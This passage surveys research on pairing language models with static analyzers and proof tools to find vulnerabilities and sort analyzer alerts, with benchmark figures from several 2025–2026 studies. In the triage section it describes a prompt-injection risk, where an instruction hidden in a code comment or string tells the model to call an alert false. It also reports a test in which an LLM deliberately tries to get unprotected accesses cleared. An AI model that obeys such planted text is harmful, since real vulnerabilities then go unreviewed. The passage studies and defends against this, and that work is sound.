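- **Protections** are pieces of code that can make an operation safe, such as a null check.

Let *o* be an obligation and *P*ₒ the set of protections that concern the same entity and are of a suitable kind. Then

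discharged(*o*) ⇔ some *p* in *P*ₒ covers *o*

The meaning of "covers" depends on the weakness. A null check covers a dereference if the dereference lies in the code the check guards. Resetting a pointer after a release covers a later access if the reset dominates that access, meaning that no path can reach the access without passing through the reset. If any obligation lacks a covering protection, the symbolic verdict is "vulnerable".

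| Weakness | Obligation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Null dereference (CWE-476) | Dereferencing a pointer | A null check that guards the dereference |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Writing to a buffer | A size check that names the same buffer |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Reading from memory | An index check for an indexed read, or a capacity check for a streaming read |
| Use-after-free (CWE-416) | Accessing an object after its release | Resetting or reacquiring the pointer in between |
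| Double free (CWE-415) | Releasing an object again | A reset in between, or an exit that prevents the second release |

A parser first collects candidates for these lists from the syntax tree. It collects more than needed because later stages can't easily recover a candidate that it misses. LeanGuard labels a candidate "high" if it matches a prepared list of risky patterns, such as calls to `free` or `strcpy`. The LLM then receives the code and the candidates, and returns a verdict, a short explanation, and any candidates to add or remove.

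Two filters limit those edits:

final facts = (candidates − permitted removals) ∪ permitted additions

The source-backed filter lets the LLM add a line only if that line exists in the source and its text matches exactly. This prevents the LLM from inventing a null check, but it can still propose a real line that protects nothing. The force-keep filter blocks the removal of any candidate labeled "high".

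Fixed rules then pair each obligation with its possible protections and write the result as a file for Lean 4, a proof assistant. Lean accepts a statement only if a small trusted core can check its proof. Here, Lean checks whether every listed obligation has a protection that covers it.

### The Linux bug CVE-2021-3640

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a use-after-free in Linux's Bluetooth code. The function `sco_sock_sendmsg` locks a socket object called `sk`, calls `sco_send_frame` to send a user's message, and unlocks the object with `release_sock`. While the lock is held, `sco_send_frame` copies the message from the user's memory, on a path where `sk` can become invalid. The call to `release_sock` may then use an object that no longer exists.

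1. The parser lists `sco_send_frame` on line 3 as a possible release of `sk`, and `release_sock` on line 6 as a later use. LeanGuard labels both "high".
2. The LLM answers that the function is safe because `release_sock` only unlocks the object and doesn't free any memory. It asks to remove line 6 from the list.
3. The force-keep filter refuses.
4. The pairing rules find nothing between the two lines that resets or reacquires `sk`, so the obligation has no protection.
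5. Lean can't prove the obligation, and the symbolic verdict is "vulnerable".

In simplified form, Lean's input is:

```text
release:  line 3, sco_send_frame(...)
use:      line 6, release_sock(sk)
checks:   none
```

The LLM was right that `release_sock` doesn't free memory, but it didn't account for what might have happened to `sk` before that call. It made the same mistake in three runs on its own, and so did two coding agents that could search the whole repository.

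In this result, Lean only finds that the list of checks is empty. It doesn't analyze the C code or prove that `sco_send_frame` can invalidate `sk`. In the official fix, the kernel copies the message before taking the lock but still calls `sco_send_frame` before `release_sock`. LeanGuard classifies the fixed version as safe because the model no longer contains the obligation on `sk`. The extraction and pairing rules therefore determine both results, and Lean's proof is only as reliable as those rules. For buffer overflows, for example, the rules can fall back on any earlier check that names the same buffer, even if the check allows too many bytes.

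### Settling disagreements

If the LLM's prediction conflicts with Lean's result, LeanGuard adds the unproved obligations to the prompt and queries the LLM once more. The second answer isn't independent of Lean's check, since false findings in a prompt can also change a model's answer. LeanGuard then grades the evidence on each side.

Lean's result gets "strong" if at least one unproved obligation matches a high-risk pattern, "noisy" if all the unproved obligations match a list of harmless patterns, "none" if Lean proved everything, and "weak" otherwise. The LLM's explanation gets "strong", "weak" or "none", depending on whether it refers to actual variables and the right weakness.

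The table shows the rules for use-after-free, with the grades in brackets. Those for other weaknesses differ slightly.

| Lean's verdict | LLM's verdict | Obligations | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (strong) | Safe (none) | At least one | Vulnerable |
| Safe (none) | Vulnerable (strong) | None | Vulnerable |
| Vulnerable (noisy) | Safe (none) | At least one | Safe |
| Vulnerable (strong or weak) | Vulnerable (any grade) | At least one | Vulnerable |
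| Vulnerable (noisy) | Vulnerable (none) | At least one | Safe |
| Safe (none) | Safe (none) | Any number | Safe |

The Linux bug falls under the first row. The LLM's explanation gets the grade "none" because it missed the risk to `sk`, so Lean's verdict takes precedence.

Stating the rule openly is an advantage, since anyone can see why one side won. But the same list of risky patterns counts twice, first by stopping the LLM from removing a candidate and later by making the unproved obligation "strong" evidence. The fifth row is also hard to defend, because the result is "safe" when both sides answer "vulnerable" and neither has good evidence. "Undecided" would be more accurate there. It would also be more accurate in the last row when the list of obligations is empty, because the parser may have missed the dangerous operation.

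### How much LeanGuard improves the verdicts

The test set has 801 functions, 403 of them vulnerable, and covers the five weaknesses in the table above. Zhao and colleagues compared LeanGuard with an LLM alone and with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which had access to the full repositories. LeanGuard and all three baselines ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results don't show how the agents perform with OpenAI's or Anthropic's own models.

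F1 rose in all fifteen combinations of weakness and baseline. The largest gain was for double free with Claude Code, where F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.54. For three of the weaknesses, these figures come from the best of three runs. Average F1 over those runs also rose in all nine combinations involving these weaknesses, and the gain was statistically significant in six.

The table gives the average precision and recall without and with LeanGuard.

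| Weakness | Baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Claude Code | 72% → 75% | 57% → 65% |
| | Codex | 67% → 75% | 54% → 60% |
| | LLM alone | 67% → 66% | 58% → 67% |
| Use-after-free | Claude Code | 84% → 78% | 44% → 55% |
| | Codex | 86% → 80% | 32% → 49% |
| | LLM alone | 61% → 67% | 22% → 39% |
| Null dereference | Claude Code | 61% → 62% | 68% → 81% |
| | Codex | 63% → 63% | 71% → 82% |
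| | LLM alone | 56% → 56% | 68% → 86% |

Most of the improvement is in recall. The agents flagged few use-after-free bugs but were usually right about those. LeanGuard found more, with somewhat lower precision. For double free with Claude Code, recall doubled to 42% while precision fell from 92% to 79%.

F1 overstates these results. As in the LLMxCPG tests, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67, and LeanGuard's averages range from 0.49 to 0.71. Accuracy, which is more informative here, rose by 2 to 7 percentage points in all nine repeated combinations but reached only 55% to 73%.

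Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the system matter. When the LLM wrote the Lean files itself, Lean rejected up to 29% of them, and recall for use-after-free bugs with Claude Code dropped from 57% to 28%. Without the parser's candidates, the system flagged nearly every function in the null-dereference tests. The researchers didn't replace Lean with an ordinary program that applies the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much the proof assistant adds. Lean may add little beyond a reliable record of which obligations remain open, because the pairing is finished before Lean runs.

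### Access control: only verified checks count

No general-purpose analyzer in the earlier comparison could detect missing authentication without a project-specific rule. Broken access control is a similar problem, in which a logged-in user can read or change someone else's data. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLINT, a detector from November 2026 that needs no framework-specific rules.

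One of the bugs it found let any user delete another user's access token, the credential that programs use to log in. In simplified Python, the code was:

```python
record = {"owner": caller.id, "token": token_id}
if not caller.may("delete", record):
    raise Forbidden()
tokens.delete(token_id)
```

Every caller passes this permission check because the code sets the owner to the caller without looking up who owns the token. The check looks proper, and the LLM classified it as such.

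For each function that handles requests, FLINT's LLM lists the accesses to stored data and the checks that protect them. FLINT accepts the list of accesses without verifying it, because an unnecessary entry can only cause a false alarm. It counts a check only after fixed rules verify it. These rules trace where each value comes from: the caller, the request, the database or a constant. In the example, nothing in `record` comes from the stored token, so FLINT rejects the check. A data-flow analysis then tests whether the remaining checks cover the access on every path.

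Some checks call library code that FLINT can't inspect, so FLINT runs the analysis twice. The first run counts only verified checks. The second also assumes that the unverifiable checks work as the LLM described. FLINT clears an access if the first run shows that it is protected, and reports a finding if the second run still shows it as unprotected. If only the second run shows that the access is protected, FLINT labels it a "lead", which corresponds to "undecided".

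Yang and colleagues tested several systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. A system tells a pair apart if it flags only the vulnerable version.

| System | Vulnerable code flagged | Fixed code flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reviews the code directly | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| FLINT's list of checks, mostly taken on trust | 71% | 37% | 39% |
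| FLINT (findings only) | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Codex | 97% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% | 80% |

The second and third rows differ only in verification, which raised the share of pairs told apart from 39% to 63%. The coding agents still did better, mainly because FLINT keeps flagging repaired code when it can't verify the new check. But on 41 other known vulnerabilities, FLINT pointed to the access that an attacker would abuse in 28 cases, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex. Claude Code also cost four to five times as much per function as FLINT.

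FLINT's strongest result is how rarely it wrongly cleared unprotected accesses. Yang and colleagues gave it 2,926 false claims about checks, each citing real code, and none led it to clear an access known to be unprotected. When they had an LLM deliberately try to get such accesses cleared, it succeeded for three of 34 known vulnerabilities on an early version and for none of the 34 on the final version. FLINT never examines accesses that the LLM leaves off its list, so this protection doesn't cover them.

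Its findings are less conclusive. In five complete applications, 49% of the request-handling functions had at least one finding. Yang and colleagues read the 24 findings in the most credible group and judged eight real or plausible, seven minor and nine wrong. They also report 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 applications, and they successfully exploited each one on a local copy of the application.

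### SeType: labels inferred and checked by the model

Wang, Xu and Asokan (2026), in *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking*, treat a vulnerability as a kind of type error. In their system, SeType, a variable can have a type written in ordinary language, such as "file path from user". Passing a value of that type to a function that opens any path it receives is an error.

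The Python version follows the program's control flow with fixed rules and uses an LLM to determine the new type after each assignment, call or branch. At each call to an outside library, it uses the LLM to judge whether the types make the call dangerous. This can catch flaws that conventional tools miss because they have no model of the library. For example, SeType identified that `pymupdf4llm.to_markdown` reads a file, information that both CodeQL and Bandit lacked.

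On 80 known vulnerabilities and their fixes, SeType's precision and recall were both 87%. CodeQL had 67% precision and 39% recall, and Bandit had 75% precision and 84% recall. On nine more recent vulnerabilities, SeType's precision and recall both fell to 78%. In 103 popular projects, SeType reported 33 problems, of which 15 were serious vulnerabilities and two were minor ones.

The LLM both assigns the types and decides whether they conflict, so this isn't an external check, despite the name. In one project with five similar SQL injections, it found four and missed the fifth because it judged that `db.query` doesn't execute a query there. A real type checker would have applied the same rule all five times. The LLM could instead describe `db.query` once, and an ordinary taint analyzer could use that description. The description could still be wrong, but a person would only have to review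 it once.

### Demonstrating the flaw

A working attack is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a missing protection. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) first flags a broad set of candidates using static detectors that LLMs wrote and refined using known vulnerabilities. An LLM then tries to prove each candidate in two ways. A proof of vulnerability makes a specially prepared copy of the program crash when the predicted error occurs. A proof of exploitability has to succeed against a running system and give the attacker a new ability, such as reading files or running code.

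A small trusted program determines whether an attack has succeeded, without relying on the LLM's description of it. To test for code execution, the program creates a random secret and a script that would write this secret to a file. If the secret appears in the file, the attack must have run the script. To test whether an attacker can read files, the program hides a secret in a file and counts the attack as successful only if it returns the secret.

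Antiproof found 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for Semgrep, six for CodeQL and at most 39 for coding agents given 30 minutes per target. In 50 widely used projects, the detectors produced 17,574 candidates. Of these, 1,212 led to an accepted proof of vulnerability and 510 to a proof of exploitability, at a total cost of $2,828. Shakevsky and colleagues chose 100 for manual review and disclosure, and 12 had received CVE numbers when they wrote the paper.

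A demonstration can still mislead if the test system is unrealistic. An LLM sets up Antiproof's test systems, and a harmless bug could look exploitable in a system with a safeguard switched off. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore review each setup by hand, which is less work than reviewing each candidate because many candidates share the same setup.

SAILOR, described in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), addresses the same risk by replaying errors against the project's unmodified code. An LLM first writes a harness for symbolic execution, and SAILOR then replays any error found with it. If the error is possible only because of the harness, the replay should fail. The replay can't detect a bug that the harness hides, as in the Android driver.

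A failed attack is also weak evidence that a bug is harmless. Antiproof produced 36 proofs of vulnerability in the virtual-machine program QEMU but no proof of exploitability. The bugs may be harmless, or the LLM may not have found the right attack. Antiproof has no test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser.

### When an unproved obligation is undecided

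Static confirmation works best when the relevant code is visible and the question has few possible answers. For example, it works well for checking the order of two statements, or for tracing the path from a web request to an SQL command if the tool has models for the libraries in between.

LeanGuard's precision for null dereferences was only 56% to 63% in a test set where about half the functions were vulnerable, probably partly because many pointers need no check. If every caller passes a valid pointer, the function is safe, but a tool that sees only the function will report an unproved obligation. Infer's Pulse avoids this by reporting an error only if it occurs regardless of the function's input.

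Use-after-free and double free are even harder to check, because the code may free the memory in another function or through an alias. Whether access control is correct also depends on what the application's owners intended. In one application, FLINT flagged over a hundred functions that the LLM had described as public by design, and analyzing the code alone cannot determine whether they should be public.

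An unproved obligation should therefore count as undecided unless there is further evidence. For a prediction that a particular operation is vulnerable, these rules cover the usual cases:

| Outcome of the check | Result |
|---|---|
| A test or attack triggers the error in the real program, in a realistic setup | Confirm |
| The tool finds no protection and shows that the error occurs on a path that can run | Confirm |
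| The tool finds no protection, but a caller, library or alias it can't follow might matter | Undecided |
| The tool finds no dangerous operation, but may have missed one | Undecided |
| An attempted attack fails | Undecided |
| The line or variable named by the model doesn't exist | Reject the explanation; the verdict is undecided |
| The tool proves that a protection covers the operation on every path | Reject, if the tool's assumptions hold |

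An unproved obligation neither refutes nor confirms a prediction of "safe". Someone should check the callers and libraries for the missing protection before the code is used.

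## Letting a model sort the analyzer's alerts

When a tool can't prove an obligation, it usually raises an alert that somebody has to read. One scan of a large company's code can produce hundreds of alerts. GPTScan and LeanGuard use fixed rules to check what an LLM proposed, but many teams now do the reverse and have an LLM decide which of the analyzer's alerts to dismiss.

Many analyzers produce mostly false alarms. Flynn and Klieber (2025), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts*, point out that there are often too many alerts to review, so users accept an unknown risk. Leaving an alert unread has the same effect as dismissing it, so filtering alerts with an imperfect model may still be better than reviewing them unfiltered until time runs out.

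Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example of a false alarm from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of Java test programs for security scanners. `param` comes from a visitor, and the program later puts `bar` into an SQL command:

```java
valuesList.add("safe");
valuesList.add(param);
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
```

After the removal, `param` is at position 0 and "moresafe" is at position 1, so `bar` is always harmless. CodeQL doesn't work out which element the program retrieves, so it reports an SQL injection. An LLM can work through the five lines and dismiss the alert. But if the last line were `get(0)`, the alert would be correct, so the LLM has to get every step right.

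### What a filter can lose

An LLM that filters alerts can only remove them. If the analyzer has no rule for a weakness, or loses track of the data, there is no alert for the LLM to judge. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the same limit for models that write code with an analyzer's help. This limit is one reason to have a model examine the code without starting from alerts.

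The filter can also dismiss real alerts, so the system's recall is the analyzer's recall multiplied by the share of real alerts the filter keeps. Studies of filters usually report only that share. If an analyzer finds 60% of the vulnerabilities and the filter keeps 90% of the real alerts, the system finds 54% of the vulnerabilities.

As with LLift, each dismissal is itself a prediction of "safe" that usually gets no external check.

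### 433 alerts at Tencent

The most detailed industrial evidence comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alerts that Tencent's own analyzer, BkCheck, had raised on the company's advertising software. The alerts concerned null dereferences, out-of-bounds accesses and divisions by zero. Reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real. In interviews, five developers and reviewers estimated that one round of review takes about 10 minutes per alert. Alerts that the first reviewer considers false go to a second reviewer, so each alert takes 10 to 20 minutes in total.

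With a basic prompt, the four LLMs in the study removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and discarded 16% to 38% of the real bugs. Two methods that combine an LLM with static analysis did much better. LLM4SA puts the code around the alert, including callers and called functions, into one prompt that can run to hundreds of lines. LLM4PFA has the LLM answer a narrower question, which is whether the program can follow the path that the analyzer reported.

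Suppose a function sets the pointer `p` to null only if `n == 0`, and later reads through `p` only if `n > 0`. If `n` doesn't change in between, no run can do both, but an analyzer that merges paths may still report a null dereference. In LLM4PFA, static analysis collects the conditions along the reported path, and the LLM judges whether they can all hold in one run. A constraint solver could settle this example without an LLM. The LLM is more useful if the second condition is something like `ready(config)`, because it can infer from the surrounding code what the condition implies about `n`. However, its answer doesn't prove that the path is impossible.

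*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) introduced LLM4PFA and reported that it removed 72% to 96% of false alarms, depending on the type of bug, and 94% to 98% at Tencent. The table shows how many real bugs it wrongly filtered out, with counts calculated from the study's rates.

| LLM used by LLM4PFA | False alarms removed (of 328) | Real bugs lost (of 105) | Alerts left to read | Precision of those alerts |
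|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 322 | 26 | 85 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 322 | 22 | 89 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 311 | 15 | 107 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 309 | 13 | 111 | 83% |

Filtering the alerts with a model raised precision from 24% to between 83% and 93%, but hid between an eighth and a quarter of the real bugs. GPT-4o and Claude each judged 401 of the 433 alerts correctly, yet GPT-4o hid twice as many real bugs. Claude left 26 more alerts to read, which would take a reviewer a little over four hours at 10 minutes each, but most teams would probably accept that to keep 13 more real bugs.

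Accuracy can be even more misleading. LineVul, an older neural detector, scored 76% by dismissing every alert.

None of the LLM4PFA results reached the 90% recall that Du and colleagues say the company expects. Du and colleagues conclude that people still need to review some alerts, but that the LLM could replace at least one round of review. This is safest if a person still checks the alerts the LLM dismisses, since the second round exists to catch real bugs that the first reviewer rejected. The LLM takes 2 to 110 seconds per alert and costs at most $0.12. They also report that its explanations cut a reviewer's time from about 10 minutes to 3, although a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could also shorten the review by leading the reviewer to accept it.

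The alerts that every method got wrong were in long functions with many branches. On average, these functions had about 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole dataset. LLMs missed boundary cases or failed to track a variable when one condition depended on several earlier ones. They also handled unusual pointer operations and deeply nested data structures poorly. Results were best for division by zero and worst for null dereferences.

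A complete queue of alerts would probably be harder to sort than the dataset, which leaves out alerts with missing code and alerts that reviewers couldn't resolve. Most of the alerts that remain involve only short pieces of code.

### When most of the alerts are real

The value of a filter depends on what share of the alerts are false. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of real alerts and dismisses 95% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 alerts are real, it dismisses 855 false alerts and 10 real ones. If 800 are real, it dismisses 190 false alerts and 80 real ones, so about 30% of the alerts it dismisses are real. Few teams would want the filter in the second case, even though its error rates are the same.

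SharpChecker, an industrial analyzer for C#, is close to the second case. *Increasing precision of static code analysis using large language models* (Panov, Shimchik and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on its alerts from 15 open-source projects. The models used can run on a company's own hardware, since customers' code is often secret. For three types of bug, 857 alerts were real and 283 were false, a precision of 75%. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters raised precision to 85% by removing 143 false alerts, but it also removed 87 real ones, so more than a third of its dismissals were wrong.

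The next table breaks down the same model's results by kind of alert and adds a fourth kind, unreachable code. For these results, the prompt included code along the reported path and the analyzer's summaries of the functions and types involved.

| Type of alert | Precision before | Precision after | False alarms removed | Real alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource leak | 87% | 91% | 20 of 54 | 13 of 374 |
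| Null dereference | 74% | 85% | 61 of 115 | 35 of 331 |
| Integer overflow | 57% | 77% | 77 of 114 | 28 of 152 |
| Unreachable code | 71% | 75% | 77 of 184 | 165 of 445 |

For unreachable code, the filter removed more than two real alerts for every false one, even though precision rose. Deciding separately for each of the analyzer's rules whether to use the filter would avoid this.

Panov and colleagues also read the LLM answers that were marked wrong. Some came from bad reasoning or missing code. In others, the LLM and the experts disagreed about what counts as a defect, which a team can partly fix by putting its criteria in the prompt. In a few cases, the experts' labels were wrong.

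### Running the model several times

LLMs can give different answers to the same question. Repeating a query and taking the majority answer helps with random errors, but not with a mistake that the LLM makes every time. Du and colleagues ran each query three times and took the majority verdict, and the losses in the Tencent table remained.

A stricter rule is to act only when the runs agree. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues call this a consistency check in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (2026). In their second method, the LLM evaluates the reasoning from several runs and chooses a verdict. They tested three mid-sized reasoning models on the Juliet, FormAI and SV-COMP collections of test programs. With these methods, the models recognized at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms in each collection. The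 consistency check alone achieved this on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI result used both methods.

These figures are much better than Tencent's, but the models and the code were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the methods. The test programs may also have been in the LLM's training data. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from Juliet programs and found that o4-mini could often still identify them. The researchers therefore relied mainly on FormAI, with their own unpublished labels.

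In the second method, the LLM judges its own reasoning, so this isn't an external check. In a stronger method from the same study, the LLM wrote a program to trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence that the alert was real. This method helps confirm alerts but, as with Antiproof's attacks, a failed attempt doesn't justify dismissing one.

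### Giving the model more evidence

ZeroFalse (Iranmanesh et al.) is meant to improve the LLM's first answer. It gives the LLM the data-flow path that CodeQL reported, the code of the functions containing the alert, and guidance written for the alert's CWE. For an SQL injection, for example, the guidance can describe how the sink behaves and which protections are common. The LLM must answer in a fixed format and use only the evidence in the prompt. CWE-specific prompts worked better than a generic prompt.

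On alerts from seven real projects, GPT-5 achieved an F1 of 0.955 and a recall of 91%, which implies a precision of almost 100%. Nearly every alert it kept was real, but it dismissed about 9% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as the best model on the OWASP programs, with an F1 of 0.91, but dropped to 0.37 on the real projects. A team therefore needs to test a filter on its own past alerts, even if the model has done well on a benchmark.

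An LLM agent can look for missing evidence itself. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), the best combination of agent and model reduced the false-positive rate on the OWASP Benchmark from 98.3% to 6.3%, compared with 23.0% for a plain prompt. Weaker models didn't consistently benefit from working as agents. The agents also dismissed some real alerts, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

*LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) reports the most striking reduction, in a smaller test that combined Semgrep with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model on 25 open-source projects. Semgrep alone gave 225 false positives, and the combination gave 20. In one of the false alarms that the LLM removed, the program had converted a user ID with `int()` before using it in an SQL query, much like `limit` in the search handler.

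The same study's 100% recall deserves more caution. SAST-Genius reported 170 real vulnerabilities, exactly as many as the reference list contains, although the list was supposed to come from expert analysis and public reports. Any vulnerability that both the experts and the tool missed would not affect the score. Semgrep had found only 125 of the 170, and a filter can't add real findings, so the system must have done more than filter Semgrep's alerts. The drop from 225 to 20 therefore doesn't measure filtering alone.

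### Letting a second analyzer decide

An LLM can prepare the evidence for dismissing an alert without deciding whether to dismiss it. In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the LLM writes a harness for the code around the alert. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer for C, then examines it. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if Eva rules out the reported error and the harness passes a set of checks.

The checks address the problem in the Android driver, where an LLM's assumption about the input could hide the bug. EVIDENT requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their C type. In one case the LLM did this, but just before calling the driver it added a line that returned early if the index was too large. EVIDENT catches this by comparing the input's range when the harness creates it with the range that reaches the driver. It also checks that Eva reached the operation named in the alert, since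 an analysis that stops earlier would report nothing there.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 alerts from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real. The table compares EVIDENT with systems in which the LLM decides, all using GPT-5.5.

| System | Who decides | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens, an LLM-based filter | LLM | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | LLM | 124 | 18 |
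| Codex, with instructions to avoid losing real bugs | LLM | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT's harness and Eva's results, given to the LLM | LLM | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Instructions to be careful helped Codex, but it still lost more than a quarter of the bugs. In the fourth row, the LLM had Eva's results but wrongly overruled them, mostly because it got wrong how C handles integers. EVIDENT also lost no bugs with three other LLMs, though the weaker ones left more alerts unresolved.

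EVIDENT's accuracy was 71%, lower than BugLens's 76.5%, because it kept more false alarms. Each alert costs about $0.50 and takes about 10 minutes. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from the same detector. The checks look for common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that the harness preserves every way of triggering the bug.

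### A procedure for triage

The following order keeps the LLM away from the decisions where its mistakes cost most:

1. **Fix the rules first.** Group past alerts by rule and count how many were false. If many have the same cause, such as a missing sanitizer entry for `int()`, correct the rule and scan again. A person then reviews that decision once, and the analyzer applies it the same way every time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that toolmakers publish false-positive rates for each rule and let users adjust the tool's sensitivity.
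2. **Send the risky alerts to a person.** These include alerts that could mean a serious vulnerability, unless a second static check can settle them. A person should also read any alert on which the LLM's runs disagree, and any in an unusually long function or one with many branches. A script can measure length and branches before the LLM sees the code.
3. **Use a second static check where a small piece of code settles the question.** This suits many alerts about array bounds and integer overflow. Dismiss the alert only if a sound tool rules out the error for every input the code can receive. If the tool times out or can't rule it out, a person reads the alert.
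4. **Let the LLM dismiss the rest only under strict conditions.** A mistake should be cheap, the rule's past alerts should be almost all false, and every run should agree. The LLM should also name the line that makes the code harmless, and a script should confirm that the line exists. If any condition fails, move the alert down the queue instead of dismissing it.

Agrawal and Ahi warn that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment or string, telling the LLM to call the alert false. Removing comments from the prompt helps against instructions hidden there, but not against those in strings. The prompt should also leave out unchecked assurances from the analyzer, such as "this index is within bounds", because *Trusting the Tool* found that most models accept a tool's assurances more often than its alarms.

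Dismissed alerts should stay on record, with the code version and the reason for dismissal. Someone should review a random sample of them without first seeing the LLM's explanation. If a sample of *n* contains no real bugs, the share of real bugs among all dismissed alerts is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for a sample of 60 and 1% for a sample of 300. With 3,000 dismissed alerts, 1% could still mean 30 real bugs.

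Small samples can miss a problem. LLM4PFA with Claude dismissed 322 alerts at Tencent, 13 of them real, and a random sample of 50 would miss all 13 about one time in nine. It is better to sample each rule separately and to take more from rules whose bugs have serious consequences. If a sample turns up a real bug, someone should reopen the other dismissed alerts from that rule. A change to the code can also undo a correct dismissal. In the OWASP example, deleting the line `valuesList.remove(0)` would put the visitor's input at position 1, and the false alert would become real.

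## Showing the analyzer's findings to the model

In triage, an LLM judges one alert at a time. Other systems add the analyzer's results to the prompt as evidence and have the LLM audit a whole function. These results include warnings, such as "nothing here stops this index from being negative", and assurances, such as "this pointer is not null at line 20". The LLM considers them alongside the code and gives the final verdict, so the outcome depends on whether it detects the analyzer's mistakes.

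### The same functions with different notes

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (October 2026) had LLMs audit the same C and C++ functions several times and changed only the analyzer's notes between audits.

They first ran a pilot to find out whether models misread the structure of code, an error that an analyzer could correct. DeepSeek's chat model predicted the output of 135 short Python programs, and the researchers checked the factual claims in its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeats. An analyzer would therefore have had no structural errors to correct in the pilot, though such errors happen in harder code, as Gemini's mistake about the string-search loop showed.

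In a second pilot, the same model audited 30 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the notes were a checklist of obligations, the number fell to 5 or 6. The model answered "safe" more often after working through the list.

The full study covers 916 such pairs from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits. Liu and Gao wrote their own analyzer so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, the analyzer lists the conditions that hold on every path to that operation, and anything the function fails to guarantee.

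The vulnerable version of one function, from the multimedia project gpac, rejects values of `pps_id` above 255 but not negative ones, and the true notes include a warning about this. To create a false assurance, the researchers replaced the warning with a note that line 12 checks `pps_id >= 0`. Line 12 is actually `return -1;`, so anyone who reads it can see that the note is wrong.

The table lists the six conditions and the number of functions for each in the main set of 187 pairs.

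| Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Everything the analyzer reports, all true | 374 |
| Only true notes about the operations that the fix concerns | 189 |
| Only true warnings about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance: the vulnerable version, with a note that the missing check exists | 83 |
| False alarm: the repaired version, with a note that a check is missing or doesn't protect the operation | 97 |

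### False assurances do more harm than false alarms

Showing the model all of the analyzer's true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). Showing it only the notes about relevant operations gave a slightly larger gain, but either gain could be due to chance.

The effect of false notes depended on their direction. The next table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for the first four configurations.

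| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions. Four of the seven models added later found significantly fewer vulnerabilities under false assurances. The losses ranged from 13 to 19 points and were largest for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

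No false alarm significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and some raised it. A model falsely told that a check is missing typically goes to the line, finds the check and judges the function safe, but one falsely told that a check exists more often repeats the claim as fact without verifying it. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

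### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that flags almost every function can't become much more suspicious, so a false alarm has little room to change its answers. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts toward its own claim:

Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

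A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

Suppose a model answers "safe" for 20 of 100 vulnerable functions when given true notes and for 30 when given false assurances, so Δ_assurance is 0.10. On 100 repaired functions, it answers "vulnerable" 40 times with true notes and 35 times with false alarms, so Δ_alarm is −0.05 and A is 0.15. If both kinds of false note changed the error rate by the same amount, A would be zero.

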